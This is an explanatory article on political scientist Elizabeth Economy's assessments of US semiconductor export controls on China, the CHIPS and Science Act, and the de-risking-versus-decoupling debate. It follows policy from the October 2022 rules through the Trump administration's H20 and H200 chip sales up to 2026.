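# Elizabeth Economy on semiconductor export controls and US-China technology decoupling

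## The chip controls and Economy's years at the Commerce Department, to 2023

Elizabeth Economy is an American political scientist who studies China's domestic politics and foreign policy. She is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and was senior advisor for China at the US Department of Commerce from 2021 to 2023. While she worked there, the department sharply restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors, the chips used in supercomputers and artificial intelligence (AI). It used export controls, which ban the sale of a product or know-how abroad or require a government licence for it. Since leaving government, Economy has commented on these controls, mostly in brief remarks, and on how far the US and China should separate their economies.

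Economy turned to chips late in her career. Her early books deal with China's environment (*The River Runs Black*, 2004) and its search for natural resources abroad (*By All Means Necessary*, 2014, written with Michael Levi). *The Third Revolution* (2018) is about Xi Jinping, and The Wire China, a business magazine, describes it as an account of how Xi gathered power to compete with or surpass the United States. *The World According to China* followed in 2022. She also directed Asia studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, for more than a decade, according to her official Hoover Institution biography, *Elizabeth Economy*. She was already at Hoover when she joined the Commerce Department, and Hoover describes her two years at Commerce as a leave. In the fall of 2023 the American Academy in Berlin hosted her as a Hoover fellow and former government adviser. She is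 also a principal at the consultancy WestExec Advisors, according to its page *Elizabeth Economy*.

Economy advised the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, on China. The chip rules came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls. The bureau's press release announcing them, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), quotes three officials, all from BIS: Alan Estevez, who ran it, Thea Rozman Kendler and Matthew Axelrod. BIS also chose Estevez and Kendler to brief the public, according to its *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022). Economy may well have had some say over so large a China measure, but that is a supposition, so the rules can't be treated as her own policy.

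When Economy discusses the department's work, she talks about persuading companies. In *Coercion and Countermoves*, an episode of her Hoover Institution podcast recorded after the 2024 election, she told the former State Department adviser Melanie Hart that Commerce had "worked to educate US business about the risks" of depending too heavily on the Chinese market. She thought this had a profound effect on firms' views, but she gave no figures. She also joked that she had never quite mastered saying only what the government told her to. Her remarks since 2023 are therefore a better guide to her views than the department's speeches.

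### How the October 2022 controls work

BIS issued the rules on 7 October 2022. Washington had previously restricted Chinese technology firms one at a time. The first Trump administration cut off Huawei, the telecoms giant, and blacklisted SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, a survey in the *American Journal of International Law* (2023), calls those efforts "scattershot" and treats the October rules as new because they cover a whole class of technology.

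Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the change of aim three weeks earlier. The US had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but Sullivan said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Under the old approach, officials could let China buy better chips as American ones improved. If the limit on what China can buy stays fixed, the gap widens every year unless China learns to make the better chips itself.

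BIS justified the rules on military grounds, arguing that China uses advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military planning and watch its own citizens. Officials were worried mostly about compute, the total processing power available for training and running AI models, rather than the chips inside weapons. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (2025), observe that a new iPhone might use 3-nanometre chips while the latest US stealth fighter still relies on 90-nanometre ones, a design some twenty years old. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller means more advanced.) In a 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez said that AI will drive future military operations and that the US wanted to keep its advantage there. Economy similarly told Nyabiage and Lo, in *How China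 and the US went from ‘90% cooperation to 90% competition’*, that the controls cover chips and equipment that "the United States believes" have military uses, which describes the government's reasoning without endorsing it.

The easiest way to see how the rules fit together is to follow a Chinese company as it tries one route after another to get advanced AI chips.

To restrict China's purchases of high-performance chips, BIS put them, and computers containing them, on the Commerce Control List, the government's register of goods that may need an export licence. American sellers now need a licence to ship them to China, as do dealers in third countries who want to resell them there. Under a separate provision based on use, sellers need a licence if they know that a controlled item will end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

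It can try to make them. For that it needs chipmaking equipment, the machines used to manufacture semiconductors, and some of these cost more than $100 million each. BIS added certain machines to the list. It also required licences for goods going to any chip factory in China that works above a set technical level, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined for three types of chip:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if they use the newer non-planar transistor designs
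- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Officials review licence applications for factories owned by Chinese companies with a presumption of denial, and decide those for factories owned by multinationals case by case.

China can try to build its own chipmaking equipment, but US rules require a licence for parts and other items that would help it develop or produce that equipment.

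China can also hire people who know how to make advanced chips. The controls cover software and technical information as well as hardware, and they forbid "U.S. persons" (American companies and individuals) to support advanced chip production in China without a licence, even by servicing a machine. Making a chip can take two months and thousands of steps, so a factory that loses its experienced engineers will struggle even if it keeps its equipment. Within weeks of the controls, many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work, according to the *American Journal of International Law* survey.

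### Why the rules reach Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan

The controls would achieve little if they bound only American firms, since the US makes none of the most advanced chips. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule to extend them abroad. DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explains that the rule covers goods made abroad if they are the "direct product" of American technology, software or plant.

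Suppose a Chinese firm designs its own AI processor and asks TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making advanced chips, to manufacture it. If the processor is powerful enough to fall under the rule, TSMC needs the US government's permission to ship it, even though no American company is selling anything to China. This is because TSMC's factory uses American machines, and the designers very likely used American software. TSMC could ignore the rule, but it would risk losing access to tools it cannot easily replace. Almost every high-end chip depends on some American technology, so the rule can keep Chinese firms from using even a Taiwanese factory.

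The controls' weak point is equipment made abroad. ASML, a Dutch company, produces the world's most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASM International, also Dutch, and Tokyo Electron of Japan make other tools that leading factories need. These firms might be able to build machines without American technology, in which case the direct product rule would not apply. The US therefore needed allied countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment to adopt matching controls. By December 2022, the press was reporting that the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to adopt their own measures.

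The Wire China pointed out to Estevez that US rules stop American companies from servicing machines in China, while Dutch and Japanese rules do not. He answered that the allies had agreed to control major repairs, which mattered more to him than routine maintenance, and that American firms had ended up close to parity with their competitors. He also recalled that some governments would have preferred Washington to impose the direct product rule on them, so they could blame the Americans for the lost sales. Estevez still favoured negotiating, because a government that has the rule forced on it has little reason to help with the next problem.

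Washington also made exceptions, giving TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix one-year licences for their operations in China. Even so, Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment fell 40 percent in November 2022, just after the controls were announced. The figure covers only one month, so it shows how abruptly trade reacted but is weak evidence of the longer-term effect.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

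Two months before the controls, on 9 August 2022, Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip manufacturing and research in the US. It provides $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in incentives for manufacturers and $13.2 billion for research and workforce training. Estevez called the act the "offense" to the "defense" of export controls, in remarks that the trade newsletter WTTL published as *Estevez at CSET*. The subsidies are supposed to help the US move ahead while the controls slow China down.

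They also deal with a different danger, American reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 37 percent to around 10 or 12 percent in three decades, and the most advanced production was concentrated in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Economy has said that the Act is about not relying too much on one source, "namely Taiwan". A war or blockade there would cut American companies off from these chips whether or not China could buy Nvidia processors. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, said that the objective "is not autarky" but secure supply chains, and that the US needed its partners to invest as well.

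One clause links the Act to the controls by barring companies that take the subsidies from investing in leading-edge chip factories in China for ten years. Raimondo presented this condition as part of the department's China strategy in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo on the U.S. Competitiveness* (2022). The State Department had a smaller role, with $100 million a year for five years. Hart told Economy on the podcast that the money went to 5G security, new sources of the minerals that chips require, talks with allies to avoid a subsidy war, and testing and packaging plants in countries such as Costa Rica and the Philippines.

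### "De-risk, not decouple"

Raimondo gave that speech at MIT on 30 November 2022, while Economy was the department's China adviser. She defended the chip controls at length. She also said that the US was "not seeking the decoupling of our economy from that of China's", and mentioned a new Commerce programme to help small American companies sell personal care products in China.

That programme illustrates two terms that dominate this debate. Decoupling is a broad separation of two economies or technology sectors. De-risking means reducing dependence and security risk in chosen sectors while other trade continues. Under de-risking, an American firm could sell shampoo in Shanghai but not processors for an AI data centre, whereas full decoupling would rule out both sales.

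The word "de-risk" entered the discussion from Europe. On 30 March 2023, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, argued in *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations* that decoupling from China was neither viable nor in Europe's interest, and that Europe should "focus on de-risk – not de-couple". She was mainly concerned about Europe's dependence on China. The EU bought 98 percent of its rare earths and 97 percent of its lithium there, and she wanted other suppliers. She called most other trade "un-risky", but she also wanted a clear line on exports and investments in sensitive fields such as microelectronics and AI, where European know-how might strengthen China's military.

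American officials picked up the phrase within a month. The Cipher Brief reported that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in the third week of April that the US did not seek to decouple. On 27 April Sullivan said at the Brookings Institution in Washington: "We are for de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling." Wang, in the *South China Morning Post*, read this as an attempt to bring Washington closer to Brussels. Sullivan paired "de-risking" with another slogan, a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies.

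The shared phrase covers both reducing dependence on China, as when Europe finds a second supplier of lithium, and limiting what China can do, as when the United States refuses to sell it an AI chip. Both reduce a risk, but the second is much easier to mistake for an attack. Some Americans thought that Sullivan's policy did not go far enough. One contributor to a collection of responses published by Brookings wrote that "decoupling is essential", because a free-enterprise economy could not coexist with a state-dominated one even if China posed no military threat.

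### Beijing's reception

China's government opposed the controls well before the new vocabulary arrived, calling them "technological bullying". Fortune (2022) reported that Xi promised a faster push for self-reliance in semiconductors at the Communist Party congress in October 2022. When he met Biden in Bali that November, he complained of "pushing for decoupling and severing supply chains". In December China took the dispute to the World Trade Organization.

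Chinese reactions to von der Leyen's speech were milder at first. China Daily (2023), a state newspaper, quoted her rejection of decoupling without hostile comment. In *Beijing's Emerging Assessment of De-risking*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Lily McElwee found that Chinese experts were briefly and cautiously optimistic, and that some hoped Europe was distancing itself from the US. Then the G7 countries endorsed de-risking in May, the European Commission published an economic security strategy in June, and Biden moved to restrict American investment in Chinese technology in August. Foreign Minister Qin Gang suggested to his German counterpart that rich countries wanted to "decouple from China in the name of 'de-risking'". In Berlin, Premier Li Qiang instead urged German chief executives to insist that companies, not governments, should judge their own risks.

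Beijing's charge of decoupling was largely right for advanced chips. In CSIS's *A Closer Look at De-risking*, Emily Benson and Gloria Sicilia call the October controls "a narrow decoupling" in goods critical to national security, which is an apt description of a rule that presumes refusal. The charge fits poorly for the economy as a whole. US imports from China reached $563.6 billion in 2022, the year of the controls. Trade between the two countries fell 15.4 percent in 2023, but restrictions on a narrow class of chips and machines could hardly have caused a drop that large on their own.

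In response, Beijing stepped up its efforts to replace foreign chips, tools and designs with Chinese ones, a policy called indigenization that dates back at least to its 2014 national chip strategy. It barred products made by Micron, an American memory-chip maker, from critical infrastructure. In the summer of 2023 it announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. McElwee thinks such retaliation partly defeats its purpose because it gives other governments another reason to depend less on China.

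When Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese leaders asked her to ease the technology controls. She refused, according to Fortune's *Gina Raimondo’s double message to China* (2023), and repeated that the US did not seek to decouple.

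## Economy's assessment of the controls, 2024 to early 2025

In October 2023, about a week after Economy came back from Washington, Peter Robinson asked her about the harshest reading of the chip controls on his Hoover Institution interview programme. He quoted the historian Niall Ferguson's claim that the Biden administration "aims to halt technological progress in China". Economy neither accepted nor rejected this. She thought the question too narrow, because the controls were one part of a strategy that also covered domestic investment, supply chains and alliances. In her later remarks, she again gave the controls only a few sentences and said far more about the wider strategy.

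### "Mixed success"

The South China Morning Post's *Open Questions* (2024) interview with Economy appeared on 30 September, five weeks before the presidential election. Nyabiage and Lo asked her how effective Biden's semiconductor policies had been. She called the CHIPS and Science Act "quite successful to date" and said it had attracted over $400 billion in private investment, on top of the $39 billion for manufacturing and $13 billion for research.

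Economy was much less sure about the export controls. She didn't think anyone had yet produced a full study of them, and her "preliminary assessment", based on what she had read, was that they were having "mixed success".

Economy was applying a stricter standard to the controls than to the subsidies. An investment total shows what companies are spending or plan to spend, but not what they would have spent without the act. Comparing that total with the subsidies alone also understates the public share. In December 2024 Economy told Jimmy Goodrich, a semiconductor specialist who advises the RAND Corporation, on her Hoover Institution podcast that private capital came to about ten times the government's $39 billion. Goodrich reminded her that the act also gives companies a 25 percent tax credit, which he thought might be worth twice the subsidies. On that rough estimate, the public is paying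 about $117 billion, or one dollar for every three or four private dollars rather than one for every ten.

Economy's caution about the controls was reasonable at the time. Goodrich told her that neither the China hawks nor the critics had an answer yet, since it takes two or three years to design a new chip and the main controls were only two years old. She was willing to "give it a couple of years", so a fair test would come at about the end of 2026.

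### Stockpiles, workarounds and homemade chips

Economy was more specific on 27 March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, when she said in Goldman Sachs' *Elizabeth Economy on Competition with China* (2025) that the controls are meant to prevent "or at least delay" China's access to the high-end chips that power AI models. The first good Chinese AI chip would show that the controls had failed to prevent access, but they would still have delayed it if the chip arrived later than it would have without them.

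She still found the overall result hard to assess. The controls had limited China's easy access to the most advanced chips and chip technology. But China had stockpiled chips and equipment and developed workarounds, and the controls had accelerated its investment in designing and making its own.

Economy gave no examples, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article that the political scientist Michael Mastanduno co-wrote and published six months later, gives many. After Washington banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, Chinese firms ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2023–24 and stockpiled less advanced versions that were still legal. Others bought through shell companies, smuggled chips in or rented computing power from foreign cloud providers. Firms also linked large numbers of weaker chips together. An expert quoted in the article estimated that a Chinese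 firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Tripling the number of chips is expensive and uses more electricity, so the controls still have some effect on a firm that gets round them.

Critics of the controls use the point about homemade chips more than any other, and Economy had already made it to Goodrich. She said China was committed to indigenization before 2022, and the controls forced it "to move faster, to invest more". Goodrich agreed that investment had grown but wasn't sure why. China had been putting money into chipmaking equipment, materials, software and memory for years, and the general breakdown in relations with the US might have pushed it to spend more even without the controls.

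*Hard Then, Harder Now* goes further than Economy and suggests that the controls may be improving China's technology. Its main evidence is Huawei's Mate 60 phone, released in 2023 with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model that rivalled American ones in January 2025. Both show that China advanced while the controls were in force, but not that it advanced further than it would have with free access to American chips, which is what the claim requires.

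In a hypothetical year without controls, China buys 100 units of compute abroad and makes 10 at home. With controls, it buys or smuggles 40 and makes 25. Domestic production more than doubles, which Chinese newspapers can report as a success, but China has 65 units instead of 110. This could reverse in later years if Chinese factories grow enough to replace all the lost imports.

Economy's claim is also about investment in chip factories, which doesn't show how many chips they produce. SMIC has made 5-nanometre chips, but it gets far fewer usable ones than TSMC. So the controls can work, at least for a while, even if indigenization speeds up. The worry is that Washington will lose its leverage once China can do without foreign tools, and Goodrich wondered whether to use it "now, later, when?"

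The full study that Economy wants might not settle the matter. From 1949 the US and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Scholars still find it hard to separate the embargo's effect from that of the Soviet economy, which made poor use even of stolen technology.

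### Investment at home

Economy told Goodrich that she would never want export controls to become "the one arrow in our quiver". She wanted Congress to fund the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act as well. In the Goldman Sachs interview she called investment in innovation, advanced manufacturing and supply chains "the most important element" of American technology strategy over the previous four years. She therefore worried that Trump's steps to freeze National Science Foundation grants and limit federal payments for universities' research overheads could undermine American innovation and competitiveness.

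Her ranking makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead. Controls can slow China down, but they don't speed the US up, and a country that cuts its own research may lose as much of its lead as its controls have gained. Controls are also of little use against technologies that don't exist yet. Goodrich had spoken to a senior figure in Chinese science who didn't expect China to catch up soon in today's applied technologies but was much more confident about quantum technology and high-energy physics. China is funding that work now, and American chip rules will barely affect most of it.

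### Where de-risking ends

In *Beyond Managed Competition*, a talk that Hoover published in November, Economy (2024) asked whether Americans "just want to de-risk" or are really trying to decouple. She said some members of Congress do want to decouple and see no advantage even in Starbucks selling lattes in China. She called for a debate about the boundaries of de-risking, though she didn't say exactly where it becomes decoupling.

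Economy fairly clearly supports letting companies that have nothing to do with national security do business in China. In *Managed Competition & Competitive Coexistence*, a companion talk, Economy (2024) described a Commerce Department working group for such companies and asked, "Why shouldn't Starbucks sell lattes in China?" She treated advanced chips differently, saying that "we" don't want people from Qualcomm, Intel or Nvidia to sell China the most advanced chips or to train Chinese scientists to develop them. She was explaining Biden's policy, but she had worked on this part of it most and gave no sign of disagreeing with it.

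Economy's remarks on supply chains suggest that she takes a broad view of risk for goods between the extremes of a latte and an Nvidia processor. She said that during the pandemic, Chinese diplomats told Germany it would get protective equipment only if it let Huawei supply its 5G network. She doesn't want the US to rely too heavily on any one supplier, even a friendly one like Taiwan.

She also told Goldman Sachs that many multinationals had begun to depend less on Chinese factories and customers. She said they could adjust their strategy if Beijing kept its promise to treat foreign firms better, but that changing course before then would be "premature". Someone who wanted full decoupling would be unlikely to leave that option open, so Economy is best described as a supporter of de-risking who hasn't specified its limits.

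She doesn't draw it in her longer writing either. Her essay "China's Alternative Order" appeared in the May/June 2024 issue of Foreign Affairs, *Can China Remake the World?* (2024), and Hoover later turned the argument into a video, *China's Alternative World Order* (2025). In the video, Economy warns that Beijing hopes to eliminate Washington's technological edge. She proposes an American vision for reforming the international system, with stronger partnerships and a bigger say for emerging economies, but doesn't mention chip controls.

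### How Economy reads Beijing

In March 2025, Economy thought China's leaders were unsure whether Trump's tariffs, investment restrictions and export controls were meant to hold back China's growth or bring Beijing to the negotiating table. If he wanted a deal, Beijing could offer concessions and hope to get chips in return. Otherwise, concessions would be pointless and it would do better to build its own chips. Economy thought Trump might relax some measures as part of a broader deal, and he later relaxed the controls on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips.

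The Chinese government may also be divided. Economy went to China with Raimondo in August 2023, and she recalls "a really good set of conversations" with officials from the premier down, on topics such as the difference between de-risking and decoupling. By the time the delegation got home, a meme was circulating that showed Raimondo advertising Huawei's new Mate phone. China's Ministry of State Security then dismissed the American approach as old wine in a new bottle. But Chinese officials called to say they hoped this wouldn't spoil the talks. Economy concluded that the security services had gained power under Xi and the commercial side of the government had not, though it still wanted more trade.

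She is more confident about China's long-term aims. When Goldman Sachs asked her which topic deserved more attention, she answered, "China's persistence." China took more than 30 years to become the leading maker and exporter of electric vehicles, but it kept going. She made a similar point to Goodrich about chips. The Chinese government put a billion yuan into the industry in 1996, according to a book on Huawei by the journalist Eva Dou, and Economy said the sums now run to hundreds of billions of dollars. She therefore doesn't expect a weak economy to make Xi give up, and thinks the US should use any pause to run "harder and faster".

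The electric car example is less reassuring for Beijing than it looks. China had been investing in chips for almost three decades when Goodrich said that the US and its allies still led in advanced chips and the equipment to make them. China also had foreign help with some of its earlier successes. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how its solar industry drew on Australian academic expertise and Californian venture capital. The chip controls and the newer limits on American investment are meant to cut off that kind of help. China's persistence is a good reason to expect a long contest, but it doesn't show who will win.

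### Pottinger's case for wider controls

Matthew Pottinger, who worked on China policy in the first Trump administration and whom Economy calls a good friend, would restrict much more than advanced chips. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), he agrees with Economy that controls are no "silver bullet" and usually delay a rival rather than stop it. But he fears a different danger, that China will come to dominate chipmaking and then cut off the democracies, much as the OPEC countries could cut off oil. His policy, which he calls "constrainment", aims less to keep chips out of China than to keep China from controlling everybody else's supply.

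Pottinger would extend the equipment controls, which stop at 16 nanometres for logic chips, to 28 nanometres. Cars, consumer electronics and advanced weapons still use chips of 28 nanometres and older. He argues that if China can't make the best chips, it will subsidise these older ones instead, and a flood of cheap chips could drive other manufacturers out of business. He suggests that the Dutch start with a "soft ban" by letting ASML's other customers jump the queue for its deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the type used for 28-nanometre chips.

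Pottinger would also limit sales of parts to China's equipment makers. The largest of them, NAURA, has bought parts from American, European and Japanese suppliers.

Pottinger sees China's drive to make its own chips as a reason to tighten the controls. Beijing announced in 2014, eight years before Biden acted, that it wanted Chinese producers to meet 70 percent of the country's chip demand by 2025. Pottinger argues that Chinese firms buy foreign technology to learn from it and then replace it, and that every sale helps them do so.

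Economy accepts much of this. She agrees that indigenization came before the controls, and she worries about dependence on a single supplier. But in her interviews and talks up to March 2025, she proposes building up other suppliers and doesn't call for a ban at 28 nanometres. Her approach costs taxpayers money, while Pottinger's ban would cost companies such as ASML much of their Chinese sales. The ban would also come late, since he concedes that China is already strong at 28 nanometres and has many of the Dutch machines. He replies that scale matters and that there is still time to stop China from building the world's largest base for such chips. That is plausible, but the ban would then be a way to limit China's market share, and allied governments may find that a weaker reason to give up sales than a military threat.

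Pottinger's chapter also says that controls need enforcement, and that BIS is badly equipped for it. At times BIS reportedly had only two officers to check how buyers in China were using American goods, and its database could give different answers to the same query. Economy came home from Washington more hopeful about the companies. She told Robinson that they had asked the government for "clarity and consistency" and said they would follow the export controls if they got it. Pottinger expects firms with money at stake to lobby for loopholes. Both are probably right about some companies, but even a cooperative company like Nvidia would need help to catch smugglers who buy through shell companies.

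They also disagree about how chips affect the risk of a war over Taiwan. Pottinger hopes that dependence on foreign chips would make Xi less confident about going to war, though he doubts it would be the deciding factor. Ferguson fears the controls could make war more likely, and has compared them to the oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on the US in 1941. Economy thinks Beijing's claim to the island is about sovereignty. She told Robinson that it "is not about the technologies", and thinks China might attack even though it depends on Taiwanese chips. If she is right, chip controls would have little effect on whether there is a war.

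### Holding the allies together

Economy's firmest view is that the United States needs to work with its allies on China. "Trying to deal with China alone will get us nowhere," she told Robinson in 2023, citing technology controls as an example. By March 2025 she was more tentative, telling Goldman Sachs that Trump's team could coordinate export controls and investment restrictions more closely with Indo-Pacific allies if he decided those alliances were a priority. She had little reason to count on this, since he had just suspended support for Ukraine and was complaining about NATO.

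The history of CoCom shows how such arrangements fail. A company that follows the rules while its competitors break them loses the sale without making anyone safer. In the 1980s, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had become much quieter. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom's rules by selling Moscow the machines to make better propellers. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Toshiba had refused at first but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were already selling similar equipment.

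CoCom also had an easier task because its members feared the Soviet Union and traded little with it. The whole Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the Netherlands faces no direct military threat from it. Beijing can also retaliate by withholding minerals that these countries' industries need.

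CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. Washington announced its chip controls before its partners were ready, which gave Chinese firms time to stock up on chips, chemicals and lithography machines. Some of the stockpiling that Economy lists among the controls' weaknesses therefore resulted from poor coordination among allies. She has pointed to several places where governments can align their policies, including the G7, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and a technology group of the Quad (the US, Japan, India and Australia). These forums often discuss the same issues, and she regards this overlap as a way to keep different partners coordinated. But such discussions are much less effective than a single control list that takes effect in every member country on the same day.

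Pottinger wants to revive CoCom, beginning with talks between the national security advisers of the US, the Netherlands and Japan. His other proposals would make this harder, because the more goods Washington restricts, the more it asks its allies to give up. Economy's focus on the most advanced chips should be easier for the allies to accept.

But even a short list of controls tends to grow. In 1976 a report for the Pentagon argued that the US should control know-how rather than finished products, much as Economy now says of chips. That was sensible, since a country that learns to make a product no longer has to buy it. But know-how has both civilian and military uses, and Washington ended up pressing its allies to restrict ordinary personal computers. The Biden administration widened its own chip controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. A former Biden official, interviewed for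 *Hard Then, Harder Now*, recalled struggling daily with the Pentagon and other agencies that wanted to control more. The debate Economy wants about the boundaries of de-risking would be useful, because allies can't be expected to commit to a limit that Washington keeps moving.

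## Chip sales, new restrictions and Beijing's countermeasures, spring 2025 to December 2026

Trump's second administration at first tightened Biden's chip controls, then began to use them in bargaining. On 9 April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China in late 2023 to stay within the American limits. The H20 has too little processing power to be much use for training large AI models, but its memory makes it very good at inference, which means running a trained model. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, points out that the restriction came on the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent.

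Beijing answered the tariffs that month by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals that carmakers and chipmakers need. In May Washington warned companies around the world that using Huawei's chips would violate US export controls, and Beijing tightened its licensing. Kelly and Hirson write in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* that the shortage of rare earths and magnets shut down important production lines in the United States and Europe and forced Trump to negotiate.

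### The H20 goes back on sale

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later the company announced that it had assurances of licences to sell the H20 in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that this was a concession in return for rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Officials also said, for the first time, that they had always meant the ban as a bargaining chip. CNAS's *Sharper* (2025) records that by August a licence required a 15 percent fee to the US government.

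Economy said in March that China's leaders couldn't tell whether Trump wanted to hold China back or get it to negotiate. Four months later, Trump's officials gave different accounts of his aim.

Rhodium Group calls Biden's refusal to raise the limit on chip sales "freeze-in-place". Trump's officials were moving towards a "sliding scale", under which American companies can sell better chips to China as Chinese chips get better. The aim is to make Huawei face competition in its home market. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

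The flaw in the sliding scale is that it gives Beijing an extra reason to support Huawei. If Washington relaxes its limit each time Huawei improves, every Huawei advance brings China both a better Chinese chip and access to a better American one. Chinese companies also remember the last three years and know that a later president could cut them off again.

In September Beijing banned Chinese firms from buying Nvidia products, showing how little it wanted the dependence that Lutnick had in mind. Its 2024 energy efficiency rules already technically barred the H20 from new installations, though nobody enforced them. Beijing did not give up on indigenization when the controls were relaxed, which is good evidence for Economy's view that China's commitment to it came before the controls.

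### Economy's conversation with Zegart

Economy doesn't seem to have said publicly whether she supports the H20 decision, the H200 sales that followed or the new restrictions of November 2026. Her closest remarks on chips are in a podcast episode she recorded for the Hoover Institution (2025) on 2 July 2025, two weeks before the H20 reversal, with her colleague Amy Zegart, who studies technology and national security. They discussed DeepSeek, whose R1 model had startled American investors that January.

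Zegart, who did most of the arguing, used to favour protecting American AI but now thought this misguided, because the technology spreads whatever governments do and much of it is in people's heads. Economy pushed back, asking, "shouldn't we be a little protective of our IP?" She thought the United States had often been too willing to share its technology and that China had sometimes just taken it. She was talking about companies that keep their AI models secret, not about export controls.

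She then asked whether DeepSeek showed that researchers could do more with less advanced chips. Zegart said yes, but added that the gap between the biggest companies and everyone else was still large. Princeton had used money from its endowment to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips in a year when Meta bought 350,000. Economy was more interested in who gets chips in America than in who gets them in China, and suggested that Nvidia might sell advanced chips to universities at a reduced price. She also thought it would be "problematic" to rely on the private sector to replace government money for basic research.

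The episode also includes a finding from Zegart's team, which traced 201 of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's five research papers: more than half had never trained outside China. This matters for the controls because Washington can do very little about researchers trained in China, though it can still refuse to sell chips.

### From the Busan truce to the H200

In a second round of escalation in September and October 2025, Washington extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign firms. China responded with a much broader licensing system for rare earths. On 30 October, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend both measures. Kelly and Hirson think this truce rests on each side's ability to hurt the other, which gives both governments a reason to reduce their own vulnerabilities quickly. Bessent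 promised to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months. China's leaders were increasingly confident that they could break the American hold on advanced chips, but over several years. If both timetables were right, the US would reduce its vulnerability first, though government officials tend to be optimistic about such deadlines.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, BIS has since approved licences case by case for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, but it isn't Nvidia's best chip. Nvidia introduced the H200's design generation in 2022 and has since replaced it.

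The best case for the sale comes from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* argues that every Nvidia chip sold in China takes money from a Chinese competitor and helps pay for the next American chip. Each sale also keeps Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Switching between CUDA and Huawei's rival platform, CANN, is slow and expensive, so developers who leave CUDA may never come back. ITIF objects to the fee because it takes money that Nvidia could spend on research. Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) reports Huang's estimate that the Chinese market was worth $50 billion that year. If Nvidia won all of it, the fee would be $12.5 billion.

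Pottinger, now a colleague of Economy's at Hoover, opposes the chip sales. The Hoover Institution's *Should China Get Nvidia Chips?* (2025) reports that he and Liza Tobin had already warned that H20 sales would undermine American security. Ten days after the H200 announcement, he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's White House on AI, published *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* (2025) in the New York Times. They call the H20 decision misguided and expect the H200 to help China's military and AI developers even more.

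In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire says he thinks Nvidia could export three million H200s in a year, which would at least triple the computing power China could add in that time. Huawei doesn't plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for at least two years, and its published plans show its next chips performing worse than its current best. McGuire regards China as equal or superior to the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so he considers chip controls the only American policy that can slow it down.

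ITIF replies that China doesn't need the H200. China already has about a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, compared with 44 percent for the US, and Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking 384 of them in one system, which competes with an Nvidia system of 72. But if Chinese companies can manage without the H200, selling it to them won't create much dependence, which weakens the rest of ITIF's case. The argument for selling is stronger if Huawei's products are still a poor substitute, but in that case McGuire is right that the sales would help China a great deal.

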